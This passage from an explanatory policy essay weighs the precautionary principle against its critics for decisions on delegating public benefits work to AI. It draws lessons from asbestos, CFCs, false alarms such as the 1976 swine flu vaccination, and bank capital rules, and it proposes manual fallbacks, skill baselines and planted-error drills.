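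The expense of a regulation can itself be dangerous, because it leaves people poorer and richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory expense to one per $50 million. A stricter US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. By those estimates, the expense would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. So a regulator who must avoid every possible risk to life can neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

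Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They dislike losses more than they value gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. At the benefits office, a claimant whom the AI system wrongly refused might make the news, but someone who waited four extra months because the office had no AI system probably wouldn't.

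The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the ability to cope with damage and recover. He argued that people predict most dangers badly and waste money preventing the wrong ones, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help with almost any danger. People also learn from small mistakes, so in his view regulators who allow no trial until someone has proved that it can't go wrong prevent the learning that makes later trials safer. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict.

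Wildavsky's argument is a serious criticism of the office's delegation cap, which depends on an untested safety factor. But it also strongly supports keeping caseworkers in practice as a manual fallback, since they are useful whatever goes wrong. Learning by trial and error requires people to notice errors while they are small, and the office went for years without noticing any. Delegation also uses up the skill and spare capacity that resilience depends on.

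### A narrower rule

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein chose an easy target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel also argues that the weak versions are not empty, because officials who take them seriously can't rely on a method that recommends doing nothing whenever probabilities are missing. Cost-benefit analysis can easily become such a method. A ministry that can't put a number on lost skill may well leave it out, which amounts to counting it as zero.

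The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases where it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He requires that reliable probabilities be unavailable, that the threats be realistic, and that the other options risk something unacceptable. The people deciding must also care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

That last condition rules out a ban on AI at the benefits office, because claimants care a great deal about faster decisions. It might allow a rule against closing the manual process. The office would give up some savings, but claimants could still get paid if the system failed.

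Sunstein (2006), a leading critic of strong precaution, later proposed narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. He also recommends special precautions against the worst case where a catastrophe is possible. The first principle applies standard option theory, as Arrow and Fisher did for natural areas. Under it, the ministry should keep its manual process ready.

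It is hard to decide what counts as irreversible. The office could rebuild its staff in 78 weeks, so the loss of staff is reversible in the ordinary sense. But claimants can wait only six weeks, so the recovery would come too late for them. The ministry could treat a step as irreversible if it would make the reversibility buffer negative.

### A century of asbestos

Even a weak precautionary principle is worth having if regulators tend to ignore early warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined whether regulators had done so for 14 hazards. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers.

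In 1906 a London doctor told an official committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs after years in an asbestos factory. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people who worked in the same room. Britain first required factories to control the dust in 1931, after a government study found scarring in about a quarter of the workers examined, but the rules covered only part of the industry. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there in the early 2020s because it usually takes decades to appear.

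For much of that century, the response lagged behind the evidence. According to the European Environment Agency, a general reason is that the costs of prevention are tangible, fall on particular people and come early, while the costs of failing to act come late and are spread widely. The benefits office has the same problem, because it would be paying now for caseworkers it doesn't seem to need, and it has no inspector to report injuries.

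Governments moved faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned of the damage in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, before research had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites UN estimates that action from 1987 onward will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes.

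The case histories in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* can't show how often early warnings are right. The second volume (2013) describes the first as covering "a selection" of hazards, and in each a warning had proved correct and action had come late. The second volume includes more successes, and PreventionWeb counts five stories in it that show the benefits of a quick response. But to judge a policy of acting on warnings, regulators also need to know about the warnings that were wrong.

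### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the first volume had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 alleged cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

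To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have regulated the activity, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 |
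| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the US requirement, from 1977, to put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. Another was the long reluctance of US regulators to let companies treat food with radiation to kill germs. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before, but the disease did less damage that year.

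The fourth false alarm did the most damage. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. The government stopped the program in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among them. By then doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths.

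One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept vaccination available as an option without exposing anyone to side effects. Other advisers thought the virus would spread faster than the doses could be distributed. If they were right, the reversibility buffer was already negative and the stockpile would not have helped.

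The review found only four false alarms in 88 cases, which weakens the critics' argument because false alarms should be most common on lists that critics of regulation compiled. But this share can't be taken as the error rate of precaution, because Hansen and Tickner did not sample from all precautionary rules and some of the 32 unsettled cases may yet turn out to be harmless. Among the cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For example, they count the flavor enhancer MSG as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. The lists may also omit the worst errors, because people rarely write about a drug that no company developed.

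How much false alarms matter depends on how regulators respond to warnings. In the earlier option value example, the ministry gained 10 at once from automating claims, then gained another 20 if the system worked or lost 40 if it went wrong. Keeping the manual process ready cost 3. With those payoffs, banning the system is better than adopting it and closing the manual process only if the chance of trouble is above 50%. Keeping the manual process ready is better than closing it if that chance is above 7.5%, provided the ministry always notices trouble in time, or above about 17% if it does so only 45% of the time. So if one in five warnings about such systems proved correct, the ministry should still pay to keep its manual process ready, but not ban the system.

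### Buffers, tests and plans for failure

Financial regulators also deal with risks that they can't predict, but they seldom respond with bans. They mostly let banks take risks and make sure that the banks can survive the losses. One exception came in 2018, when the EU's markets regulator stopped firms from selling binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices, to ordinary investors.

Capital requirements let banks absorb losses from any cause, which is resilience in Wildavsky's sense. They work because a bank's losses are financial and can be covered with other money. Nothing similar could have protected asbestos workers, because a financial reserve cannot replace damaged lungs.

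Regulators also test whether the capital is enough. In 2009 the Federal Reserve estimated how the 19 largest US bank groups would fare in a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them. But a stress test finds only the weaknesses its scenario covers. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, so it would have missed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which lost money because rates rose.

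Since the 2008 crisis, the largest banks have also had to write "living wills" that explain how the authorities could close them without public money or wider panic. In April 2016 US regulators rejected the plans of five big banks, and in December they barred one of them, Wells Fargo, from some kinds of expansion because it had not fixed its plan. But a plan is useful only if the authorities are willing to carry it out. Credit Suisse had one when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities feared that following it would spread the crisis, so they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees.

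### What carries over to delegation

AI delegation has something in common with each of these fields and lacks something that each of them has.

| | Pollutants | Fisheries | Banks | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harmful quantity measured? | Usually, once someone suspects it | Catches are counted, stocks estimated | Yes, though accounts can hide losses | Delegated work can be counted; lost skill is rarely tested |
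| Are its dynamics known? | Often in part | Roughly, from models of growth | In part; runs are sudden | Hardly at all |
| Is there a historical baseline? | Often, from old samples | Sometimes, and often already depleted | Yes, decades of accounts | Only if someone tested staff beforehand |
| Who can enforce limits? | National agencies, some treaties | Governments, weakly on the high seas | Regulators who can close a bank | A ministry over its own offices; nobody worldwide |
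| Does the harm reverse? | Ozone loss over decades, asbestos disease never | Often, but sometimes slowly | Money can be replaced | Quickly at first, later over years |
| Do rivals abroad gain from restraint? | Sometimes | Yes, where stocks are shared | Somewhat | Hardly for a benefits office, greatly for AI developers |

A delegation limit can take the same form as a catch limit, because a ministry can count claims as easily as a fisheries agency counts landed fish. But any number in a delegation limit is provisional. Biologists can derive a safe catch from how fast a stock grows, whereas nobody knows how fast caseworkers lose their skill, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether experienced doctors lose any skill at all.

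The missing baseline is easier to fix, but only before delegation starts. Scientists can measure the air of past centuries from bubbles in old ice, but an office can't learn from its archive how well its present staff would manage without AI. The archive only records what caseworkers decided and how long they took. Testing the staff before the office buys its first AI system would take a few days and is probably the cheapest precaution available.

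The idea of a buffer carries over well from banking to manual fallback, but a reserve of people needs regular work and has to match the tasks that the institution can't do without. A bank can hold the same capital for ten years and use any dollar of it to cover any loss, whereas people lose skills they don't practice, and a caseworker who is good at disability claims can't necessarily decide pensions.

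The equivalent of a financial stress test is a drill with the AI system switched off. Planting known errors would be a better test for slow harm. Airports insert fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. The ministry could slip closed claims with known errors into the officers' queue and count how many wrong refusals they sign. This would test whether officers can notice when the system is producing wrong decisions without breaking down, which an outage drill can't test. Officers should know that such tests happen, and someone must make sure that no planted decision reaches a claimant.

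Bank regulators' powers are also worth copying. An inspector who oversees delegation to AI would need the right to arrive unannounced, order a day of manual work and reject a fallback plan that fails. A ministry can give itself those powers over its own offices.

Restraining AI development worldwide is much harder than restricting CFCs was. The agreement on CFCs discouraged countries from staying out by restricting members' trade in CFCs with them. A similar rule for AI might restrict chip sales to countries that refused to join. But AI services cross borders more easily than gas cylinders do, and countries would give up far more because AI, unlike CFCs, has no ready substitute.

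### The price of delay

Sunstein's point about new drugs also applies to medical AI. In the Swedish breast screening trial, doctors with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a country that screens a million women a year waited two years for more evidence on how AI affects radiologists' skill, its doctors would find about 2,800 fewer cancers at screening in that time. Some of these cancers would turn up later anyway, and some would never have caused harm, but for other women the delay could be fatal.

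Delay also does harm where nobody's life is at stake. If AI cuts the wait for a disability decision from five months to one, then in every year without it, each successful new claimant waits four months longer, often on little money. Nobody can estimate the harm from delaying the most valuable uses, such as finding treatments for diseases that have none, because nobody knows what AI would have found.

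The European Environment Agency is concerned that people overlook harms that arrive late and spread widely, while Sunstein is concerned that they overlook benefits lost to precaution. A government will probably neglect whichever has fewer people to complain about it. Suppliers and budget officials will remind a ministry what AI could save, but hardly anyone will point out that caseworkers are losing a skill. Nor does anyone speak for patients who would gain from a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

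This favors safeguards that let people benefit from a technology while the evidence comes in. Hospitals, for example, can use AI in breast screening now while radiologists keep in practice on old scans. A moratorium is harder to justify because it withholds all the technology's benefits for as long as it lasts. It makes sense mainly where the harm would be very large, no buffer could absorb it, and waiting would teach people something they couldn't learn more safely from a trial in a few places.
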